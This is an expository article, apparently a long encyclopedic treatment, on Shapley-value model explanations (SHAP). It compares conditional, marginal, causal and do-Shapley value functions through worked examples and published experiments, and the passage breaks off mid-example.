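# Causal and associational readings of Shapley explanations

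## What does a Shapley explanation compute?

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. The method comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people might share what they earn together. Most users know it as SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

The pieces of information are the model's features. Suppose a city trains a model to predict how many bicycles people will rent on a given day, with the season, the temperature and the day of the week as features. Training produces a function $f$ that turns any list of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into a number, the model output $f(x)$. For one Saturday in April the output is 5,200 rentals. The average output over all the days in the data, written $E[f(X)]$, is 4,500, and this average is the baseline. The explanation accounts for the gap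 of 700, perhaps with 400 for the temperature, 350 for the day of the week and −50 for the season. In symbols,

$$f(x) = E[f(X)] + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take this equation as a sensible demand on any method of this kind. Plenty of different shares would satisfy it, though.

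Whether the 400 can be read as anything like the number of rentals that the warm weather caused depends on two choices made before the calculation: how to handle features whose values are treated as unknown, and whether to explain the model's output or the real number of rentals.

### Sharing out a total

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing the total in 1953, for games in which players gain by working together. The rule starts with a number $v(S)$ for every coalition, or group of players, $S$, which is the amount that group can secure by itself. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave a convenient way to calculate each player's share. The players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's share is the average, over all orders, of the amount by which $v$ rises when that player joins.

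One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own nothing but their labour. To put figures on it, suppose there are two peasants, and that with the landlord, one can raise a crop worth 6 and both together a crop worth 9. Without the landlord there is no crop. A landlord who arrives first adds 0, one who arrives second adds 6, and one who arrives last adds 9. The landlord's share is the average, 5, and the peasants split the remaining 4 equally.

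Written as a formula, with $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, the share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the value player $i$ adds by joining the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, this fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when it has one member, and 1/3 when it has two.

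Shapley proved that this is the only rule with the following four properties. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the whole amount, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. *Symmetry* means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The *null-player* property means that a player who never adds anything receives zero. *Linearity* means that if one game's $v$ is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. For predictions, this means that the explanation of an average of two models is the average of their explanations.

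Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to single predictions by treating features as the players. They wanted to fix a fault in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", hiding either input alone leaves the value certain to be 1, so these methods give both inputs zero credit. That cannot be right, because hiding both lowers the chance of a 1 to 3/4. Averaging over orderings solves the problem. Whichever input is revealed first raises the expected value from 3/4 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 1/8 on average, and the two shares add up to the missing 1/4.

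Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation. A model with 20 features has 2²⁰ coalitions, slightly more than a million, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed sampling the orderings at random instead of going through them all.

### The value function

In the cornfield, $v(S)$ is a fact about farming, but a predictive model does not come with a $v(S)$. Ideally, it would be the model's output "when only the features in $S$ are known", but the bicycle model needs a season, a temperature and a day before it returns anything. Choosing a value function therefore means deciding how to fill in the features outside $S$, and Shapley's formula does not determine that choice.

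People have filled the slots in several ways. In earlier work Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the classifier on every subset of features; in the 2010 paper they kept the one trained classifier and averaged over all possible values of the unknown features, each counted as equally likely. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their method to cover a range of other explanation techniques. A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and defined its value function as a conditional expectation,

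$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

where $X_S$ stands for the features in $S$ and $x_S$ for their values in the case at hand. If a user knows only that the day is hot, the unknown season follows its distribution among hot days, and summer gets most of the weight. Shares computed this way are conditional Shapley values. Such expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee offered a shortcut: assume that the features are independent of one another, and draw the unknown ones without regard to the known ones. That gives

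$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})],$$

and marginal Shapley values. The paper that made the method popular thus contains two value functions, one as the definition and the other as an approximation to it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was itself the right definition. Researchers have not since agreed on which definition is right, or even on which is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal one as dominant and notes that the most widely used software computes it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the variant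 for models built from decision trees, use marginal values by default, and treats the choice as open.

The four properties cannot determine which value function to use, because they hold for every $v$. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties, but their derivation also assumes a definition of what it means for a feature to be missing. The properties also concern $v$ rather than $f$, so under some value functions a feature that $f$ ignores can still change $v(S)$ and receive a share. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based work.

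In one situation the choice makes no difference. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2,$$

let the two features be independent with mean zero and no causal link between them, and take the case $x = (1, 2)$. The output is 8 and the baseline is 0. Knowing only the first feature gives $v(\{1\}) = 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 = 2$, because the second feature still averages zero. Knowing only the second gives $v(\{2\}) = 2 \times 0 + 3 \times 2 = 6$. In the order "first, then second" the features add 2 and 6; in the reverse order the second adds 6 and the first adds $8 - 6 = 2$. The shares are 2 and 6 either way. Lundberg and Lee state the general rule for linear models with independent features: each share is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean.

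Now suppose the features depend on each other, so that the second averages 0.5 when $X_1 = 1$, though both means are still zero. The conditional value function gives $v(\{1\}) = 2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. The marginal one still gives 2, because it uses the second feature's overall mean of zero. The resulting shares therefore differ. To know what would happen if the first feature were *set* to 1, a user also needs to know why the two features move together.

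### Association and intervention

Two variables are associated if learning the value of one changes what to expect of the other. For example, rain is more likely when a barometer's needle falls. An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, because the needle's position then no longer depends on the air pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X = x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average of $Y$ over the cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$, and $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average of $Y$ if someone set $X$ to $x$ in every case.

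To work out the second quantity without running the experiment, one needs a picture of what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly causes. Heskes and colleagues use the example

season → temperature → bicycle rentals.

A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable. Here the temperature would be a function of the season plus chance variation, and rentals would be a function of the temperature plus chance variation. The intervention $do(\text{temperature} = 13)$ replaces the temperature equation with the value 13 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The season then no longer affects the temperature, but the temperature still affects rentals.

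Temperature is a mediator in this graph because it passes the influence of a cause on to an effect. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even if neither affects the other. In a holiday town, for example, summer brings both warm days and full hotels. A collider is a common effect. Good cooking and a good location both help a restaurant survive, so among restaurants that have lasted ten years, the ones in bad streets tend to have better cooks. The two qualities may be unrelated across all the restaurants that ever opened, but looking only at the survivors, called conditioning on the collider, creates an association between them.

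The holiday town shows how far the two kinds of average can differ. Suppose half the days fall in summer and half in winter, that 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days are warm, and that hotels are 90% full in summer and 50% full in winter whatever the weather. Of all warm days, 80% are summer days, so average occupancy on warm days is $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 50 = 82\%$. If the town somehow warmed every day of the year, half of those days would still be winter days, and average occupancy would be $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 50 = 70\%$, the same as before. With $z$ for the season, the two calculations are

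$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\,p(z \mid x), \qquad E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\,p(z).$$

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The first weights each season by its frequency among warm days, and the second by its frequency in the whole year. The second can be used only if we know that the season is the confounder and have a record of it. An effect is identifiable when the data and the graph together are enough to compute it.

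For the two dependent features, the effect of setting $X_1$ to 1 depends on the causal graph. If the whole association comes from $X_1$ causing $X_2$, setting $X_1$ to 1 raises $X_2$ to 0.5 on average, and the expected output is 3.5. If instead $X_2$ causes $X_1$, or a confounder affects both, $X_2$ stays at its usual mean of zero, and the expected output is 2. Observing the two features would not reveal which case holds, because different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution. Heskes and colleagues construct four such structures for a pair of features. A value function that accounts for the graph, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, produces causal Shapley values. As *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes, this changes only $v$, so the formula and its four properties are unchanged.

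### The output and the outcome

Every value function so far averages $f$, the model's output. The model was built to predict the outcome $Y$, which can behave quite differently from $f$.

A model trained on the holiday town's records, with the weather as its only feature, returns 82 for a warm day and 58 for a cold one, and its average output is 70. On a warm day, the weather is credited with the full difference from the average, which is 12. The conditional, marginal and causal value functions all give this result because there is no other feature to fill in. The 12 correctly describes the model. It is even causal in a narrow sense, because changing the input from "cold" to "warm" raises the output, but warm weather has no effect on the hotels.

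Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, and they add in a footnote that their $Y$ stands for what the algorithm returns, not for anything in the world outside the computer. Readers can easily miss this distinction because software and papers often call marginal Shapley values "interventional". This intervention changes only the numbers that enter the model, not the real conditions they describe, such as the weather. Sarpong and Commey, who are concerned with effects in the world, write that most attribution methods compute associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

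To explain the outcome itself, one can replace $f(X)$ with $Y$ in the causal value function. The resulting shares are called do-Shapley values. In the holiday town, the weather's share is $70 - 70 = 0$. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives efficiency in a general form that still holds here, in which the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. That total is now a change in the expected outcome, so it need not match the model's prediction. For the independent features with shares 2 and 6, the do-Shapley values would be the same if the real outcome followed the model's equation, apart from chance variation, and no confounder linked the outcome to the features.

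| Shapley values | Value function $v(S)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | What output should one expect after learning the features in $S$? |
| Marginal | $E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$ | What is the average output with the inputs in $S$ fixed and the others drawn without regard to them? |
| Causal | $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | What output would follow from setting the features in $S$ in the world, so that the features they cause change too? |
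| do-Shapley | $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | What real outcome would follow from setting the features in $S$ in the world? |

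## Should a missing feature be filled in by conditioning or by intervention?

Features in real data are almost never independent, so anyone who runs SHAP has to choose between conditional and marginal values or accept the software's default. Lundberg and Lee had treated the marginal version only as a shortcut to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues preferred the marginal version and argued that researchers who were trying to better estimate the conditional expectation were making SHAP worse. By the time they wrote, the SHAP developers had already changed the package's explainer for tree models to use marginal values.

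### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Their central example has two features. Let $X_1$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 .$$

The program does nothing with its second input. For the case $x = (1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the baseline is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to share out. The four coalitions have these values:

| Known features $S$ | Conditional $v(S)$ | Marginal $v(S)$ |
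|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for $X_2$ differs. Someone who learns that $X_2$ is 1 can infer that $X_1$, which it copies, is also 1, and so expects an output of 1. The marginal calculation fixes $X_2$ at 1 but draws $X_1$ without using that information, so the output is 1 half the time.

Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join, the conditional shares are

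$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + (1 - 1)\right] = \tfrac14 ,$$

and the marginal shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(1 - \tfrac12\right)\right] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\right) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0 .$$

Conditioning gives half the credit to an input that a programmer could delete without changing a single output.

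An exact copy is an extreme case, but weaker dependence has the same effect on a smaller scale. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional shares for a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \left(\beta_1 + \tfrac12\rho\beta_2\right)x_1 - \tfrac12\rho\beta_1 x_2 ,$$

with the mirror image for $\phi_2$. In the earlier example with $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and $x = (1, 2)$, a correlation of 0.5 moves the shares from 2 and 6 to 1.75 and 6.25. If the model does not use the first feature at all, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, that feature still receives $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$.

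This is consistent with the null-player property because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, the property concerns $v$ and not $f$. In the conditional game, the copy raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1 when it joins first, so it is not a null player. The marginal game has a different $v$, to which the copy never adds anything.

Ruling out credit for unused inputs requires an extra condition that refers to $f$ itself. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses one that Sundararajan and Najmi had proposed, called Dummy, which says that an input gets zero if changing it never changes the output of $f$. Marginal values satisfy Dummy and conditional values do not. But Dummy is not one of Shapley's own properties, so it takes a further argument to show that explanations should satisfy it.

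Symmetry also needs careful interpretation. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that two inputs can get different shares even when the model treats them identically. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, the features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2, with averages of 1.9 and 1.5. At $x = (2, 2)$ the shares are 0.1 and 0.5 under either value function. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the second feature is further from its average and so accounts for more of the output's distance from the baseline.

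### Intervening on the program's inputs

The argument for marginal values is causal. A Shapley explanation is meant to measure how far each input is responsible for the output, so $v(S)$ should measure what happens to the output when we set the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$. Conditioning can also include the effects of inputs outside $S$. If a common cause links $X_1$ to $X_2$ and $X_3$, observing $X_1 = x_1$ also changes the distribution of $X_2$ and $X_3$, and some of the resulting change in the output comes from them.

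Janzing and colleagues distinguish two things that are both usually called a feature. The real feature $\tilde X_j$ is a property of an object in the world, such as a patient's weight. The input $X_j$ is the number entered in the program's weight field. The two are normally equal because the real weight determines the number, so the causal graph has an arrow from $\tilde X_j$ to $X_j$. It also has arrows from all the inputs to $Y$, which in their paper is the program's output. The real features may affect one another in any way, but the inputs do not, because typing a new number in the weight field doesn't change the number in the age field.

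Now set the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$ by hand. This cuts the arrows that ran into them from the real features. The other inputs still follow their own real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves. In symbols,

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] &= \sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) \\
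&= \sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_{\text{rest}}) \\
&= E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})] .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the output is $f$ of the inputs. The second holds because no arrow leads from the inputs in $S$ to the others. The result is the marginal value function. The conditional value function would have $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$ in the second line, which would imply that entering a patient's weight into the model could change the patient's age.

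The argument assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true of every program. It doesn't require knowing how weight and age are related. Because its conclusion holds however the real features affect one another, it describes causation only within the program, not among those features. Janzing and colleagues make the same point, and add that in the world the predicted attribute may even cause the features, as when a program predicts a disease from symptoms that the disease causes.

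### Experiments with a built-in answer

Both sides ran experiments, and each side's method won its own.

Janzing and colleagues used linear models because these come with an obvious way to split the output. If $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, then

$$f(x) - E[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(x_j - E[X_j]) ,$$

and they took each term of the sum as the correct share of its feature. In the first simulation they drew three features from a normal distribution with a random pattern of correlations, set one coefficient to zero, drew the other two at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. A second simulation had ten features, three of them with a coefficient of zero.

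For real data, they used smartphone sensor recordings with 10,299 rows and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained its output for a random row. The model didn't have to predict well, because they only needed to know its coefficients. They present the results as histograms of errors, without summary statistics. The marginal values were closer to the correct shares than the conditional ones, and in the simulations they were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

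The experiment's result was almost guaranteed, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model is $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ whether or not the features are correlated, as Chen and colleagues mention in passing. Any error in the marginal values was therefore sampling noise. The experiment usefully measures how far conditional values differ from marginal ones in realistic data, but it cannot show which of them is right.

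The work that Janzing and colleagues were answering has the same weakness in reverse. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start from the idea that $v(S)$ should be as close as possible to $f(x)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is the natural choice because it minimizes expected squared error. On this view, the marginal calculation in Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, is a poor approximation, and Aas and colleagues set out to improve it.

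Four methods have been tried for estimating the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. The first assumes that all the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The second, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only to model the dependence between features. The third averages over the training cases, giving more weight to those whose known features are closer to those of the case being explained. If every training case is weighted equally, this becomes the marginal calculation. The fourth uses the weighted average when there are up to three known features and one of the normal-based methods when there are more, because close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows.

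With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods from Aas and colleagues beat Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a test with ten skewed features and a model built from decision trees, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best of the combined methods. TreeSHAP's error was 1.181, although it was supposed to allow for some of the dependence. But Aas and colleagues computed the "true" Shapley values for these comparisons from the conditional value function. The results therefore show that their methods estimate conditional values well, and that marginal values are a bad substitute when conditional ones are wanted.

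In their last example, they trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features that summarise a year of customers' balances and transactions, and sorted the features into twelve groups of related ones. For one customer, the combined method found that one group raised the predicted probability of default more than any other, while Kernel SHAP found that the same group lowered it the most. A bank that had to give this customer a reason would give opposite reasons from the same model and data, depending on the value function.

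### Inputs that cannot occur

A more serious objection to marginal values is that some of the inputs they require are impossible. The software fixes some features and draws the rest without regard to them, so it combines values from different cases. Rozenfeld, who favours marginal values, gives the example of a model whose features are age and whether the person has a driver's licence, for which this method produces fourteen-year-olds with licences. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show the same problem with images of handwritten digits, where pixels from one digit land in the middle of another. The "data manifold" is the region of possible inputs in which real cases lie, so writers in this field call conditional values on-manifold and marginal values off-manifold.

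Training tells a model nothing about how to behave outside that region, and accuracy tests do not check it. The copied feature shows what can go wrong. Real cases are always $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. Compare $f = x_1$ with a second program,

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2) .$$

The bracket is zero on every real case, so $f$ and $g$ give identical outputs and no test on real data could distinguish them. The marginal calculation also evaluates them at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where $g$ returns 11 and −10. At $x = (1, 1)$, the marginal shares are 1/2 and 0 for $f$ but 5.5 and −5 for $g$, while the conditional shares are 1/4 and 1/4 for both.

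Frye and colleagues make the general point that when features always satisfy some equation, one can add multiples of that equation to a model without changing its output on real cases. The resulting programs have different marginal values but the same conditional values. The marginal values do correctly describe $f$ and $g$, which are different programs, but most people who ask for an explanation want to know how the model behaves on cases it will actually be given.

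Intervention, which produces marginal Shapley values, also gives dishonest developers a way to hide unequal treatment. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal value for sex, averaged over many people, was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks, presumably because other columns carry most of the same information. The zero correctly shows that the second network doesn't use the column marked "sex", but it is worthless as evidence that the network treats men and women alike, since the predictions barely changed.

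In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) describe how Slack and colleagues started with models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. By changing only how such a model responded to unrealistic inputs, Slack and colleagues could reduce that feature's marginal Shapley value to zero.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct answer did not depend on either value function. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a standard tool for spotting unusual cases, which separated the two kinds of point perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest shares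 to the first five features. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal explanations failed because splicing a point whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 produces something that looks like an outlier, even when neither original point was one.

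This is better evidence than either side's earlier benchmark, but it still slightly favours conditioning because the correct answer describes how the data arose. A forest can tell the two groups apart perfectly while relying on some of the five features more than others, and an explanation that reported this unequal reliance would be marked wrong.

Conditional values have their own practical problem because they must be estimated. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) consider averaging the model's output over the rows of data that match the known features. With continuous measurements, usually only the row being explained matches exactly, so $v(S) = f(x)$ as soon as one feature is known, and every feature gets an equal share whatever the model does. They prove that a popular alternative, training a second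 model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs, has the same solution if the second model is flexible enough to fit the data perfectly. They also argue that changes to a model in regions with little data can distort conditional values too, even accurately computed ones.

Researchers are still developing ways to estimate conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* estimates the conditional expectations with large models pretrained on tables of data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two current packages, shapr and xplainfi, return conditional importances without confidence intervals of known reliability. A user who switches to conditional values to avoid impossible inputs therefore introduces an estimation error of unknown size.

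### Interventions restricted to the data

Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three people who had made the causal case for marginal values, later accepted the objection about impossible inputs. With Taufiq they proposed to keep the intervention but discard the unrealistic cases it produces. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal Z] ,$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is a region that the user considers realistic. In practice one trains a classifier to recognise realistic inputs, generates the spliced cases as before, and averages the model's output over those that pass.

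The definition gives an awkward result for the copied feature, because the unused feature gets credit again. The only realistic points are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Setting $X_2$ to 1 and discarding the impossible $(0, 1)$ leaves only $(1, 1)$, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$ and each feature's share is 1/4.

If the copy is imperfect and matches the original 90% of the time, all four combinations occur. If $\mathcal Z$ includes all of them, ManifoldShap discards nothing and returns the marginal shares of 1/2 and 0. The conditional shares are 0.3 and 0.2, because learning that $X_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. ManifoldShap therefore uses only whether combinations occur, not how often. This protects it against impossible inputs and prevents most of the credit that features would get merely for being correlated, but the result depends on which rare combinations the user includes in $\mathcal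 Z$.

Yeh and colleagues took a different route and multiplied the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. In its simplest form, with a reference case $x'$ to supply the absent values,

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}) .$$

Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product of $f$ and $p$, which can be very different from $f$. Their counterexample has two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model. The product therefore depends only on $x_2$, and $x_1$ gets a share of zero even though it alone determines the model's output.

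### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues, who include both Lundberg and Lee, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They described marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values with a health survey of 25,535 people. They used a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI) although it was available. When they computed Shapley values for all five features, the marginal value of BMI was zero for everyone, while the conditional values gave BMI some credit and the other features less. They suggest that conditional values can therefore reveal when a model draws on a sensitive feature that its developers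 removed, through other features correlated with it. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could do so too.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses lending as a case that favours marginal values. It trains a logistic regression to predict default from the records of LendingClub, a lending website. For each applicant, it ranks the features by Shapley value, then sets up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time, to see how quickly the predicted risk falls. The risk falls much faster with the marginal ranking, which suits an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form led to a refusal. However, the test is biased towards marginal values, because the score in a logistic regression is linear, and for a linear score a feature's marginal value equals the change from setting that feature to its average. The test also assumes that entries can be changed one at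 a time, although an applicant who closes a bank account may change several at once.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports conditional values with an example from cancer research. The researchers used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 at every point in the list than ranking by marginal values. When the lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one, the dropped gene has a marginal value of zero, but conditional values give it part of the credit.

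Conditional values still do not identify causes, because they spread credit in the same way to genes that merely correlate with one of the 40. But a list with more true causes near the top is still useful to a laboratory choosing genes to test, because the experiments will separate the causes from the correlated genes. Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar result. They used marginal values and replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

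Frye and colleagues give a more exact account of what "true to the data" means. Suppose a classifier is so good that its output equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of the label $y$. Then

$$v(S) = \sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x_{\text{rest}}) = p(y \mid x_S) ,$$

and the model has dropped out of the formula. The shares now describe how much each feature helps to predict the label. They checked this with a survey of drug use, in which a model predicted whether a person had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single model. A person's use of ecstasy may be excellent evidence that they have taken LSD without having led to it, and conditional values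 measure only the evidence.

### Does conditioning treat correlation as causation?

Rozenfeld rejects the truce, on the ground that conditional values make a causal assumption that is almost always false. The argument begins with two features and two opposite causal stories. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and one lets the cause join before its effect, the shares are

$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) .$$

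If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, they are

$$\phi_1 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}), \qquad \phi_2 = v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset) .$$

With the conditional $v$, the average of the two stories' attributions equals the conditional Shapley value. For the copied feature, the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1/2)$, which average to $(1/4, 1/4)$.

Rozenfeld then returns to the graph that separates real features from program inputs. Setting one input by hand should not change the other. Conditioning on the first input does change the second, as though the first caused the second, and conditioning on the second implies the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning "assumes causation based on correlation" for any number of features, and that one should use marginal values whenever features are correlated. Rozenfeld considers impossible inputs a practical problem caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate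 badly.

The identity alone proves less than this. With two features, the two stories are the two orders in which the features can be added, and Shapley's formula averages over those orders whatever $v$ is. The argument depends on reading $v(S)$ as the result of an *intervention*. Someone who reads it as an expectation after *learning* the features in $S$ makes no causal claim. A doctor who learns that the copied feature is 1 is correct to expect an output of 1. So Rozenfeld's criticism succeeds against the many people who treat conditional values as the effects of features on the output, but it does not refute the informational reading.

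More data would help with feature combinations that are rare, but some combinations are impossible. In the copied-feature example, no amount of real data can show how a program should respond to $(1, 0)$, yet that response alone determines whether the shares are 1/2 and 0 or 5.5 and −5.

### The word "interventional"

Marginal values are commonly called "interventional SHAP". The name comes from the argument about program inputs and is accurate within that argument. Chen and colleagues write the marginal value function as $E[f(x) \mid do(S)]$ and explain that they intervene by "breaking the dependence" between the features in $S$ and the others. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still list it as the "marginal (interventional)" value and describe it as a hard intervention.

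The same notation, however, has a second and more natural meaning. As Taufiq and colleagues point out, $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ equals the marginal value function only when no feature in the graph affects another. This is true by construction when the graph represents the fields of a form. If the graph instead represents the actual characteristics of the patient who filled in the form, the expression defines causal Shapley values, whose size depends on how those characteristics affect one another.

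To avoid the confusion, *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) proposes calling conditional values "observational", marginal values "model-specific", and values that follow effects through the world "causal". In Basu's example, a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and a model predicts lung cancer from smoking alone. The gene's marginal value, also called interventional, is zero because the model does not use the gene. Yet intervening on the gene, if that were possible, would change who smokes and therefore what the model predicts.

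The opposite mistake is easier to make and more dangerous. In the mortality model of Chen and colleagues, a larger waist and higher systolic blood pressure both lower the predicted risk of death, and the marginal shares correctly reflect this. A patient who took "interventional" to mean that changing these features would change their actual risk would try to gain weight around the waist and raise their blood pressure.

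## Why can a correct explanation of a model mislead about the outcome?

A patient who tries to gain weight because a larger waist lowers a mortality model's output has understood the model correctly, but is mistaken in expecting the weight gain to lower their actual risk of death. Training fits a model's output to the recorded outcomes using any feature that helps, whether it causes the outcome, results from it or merely accompanies it. A faithful explanation of the model therefore reflects associations that may not be causal.

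*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. A negative Shapley value for asthma would describe this model accurately. The pattern in the records was real, because a standing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The low predicted risk was a good forecast for patients treated under that policy, but a doctor who took it as a reason to send an asthmatic home could kill the patient.

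### A discount that seems to drive customers away

An invented example makes the problem exact. A company offers discounts to customers whose subscriptions are about to run out. Let $N$ be how much a customer needs the product, which the company doesn't measure, $D$ the discount relative to the average one, and $Y$ a score for renewal. Need has mean 0 and variance 1, and

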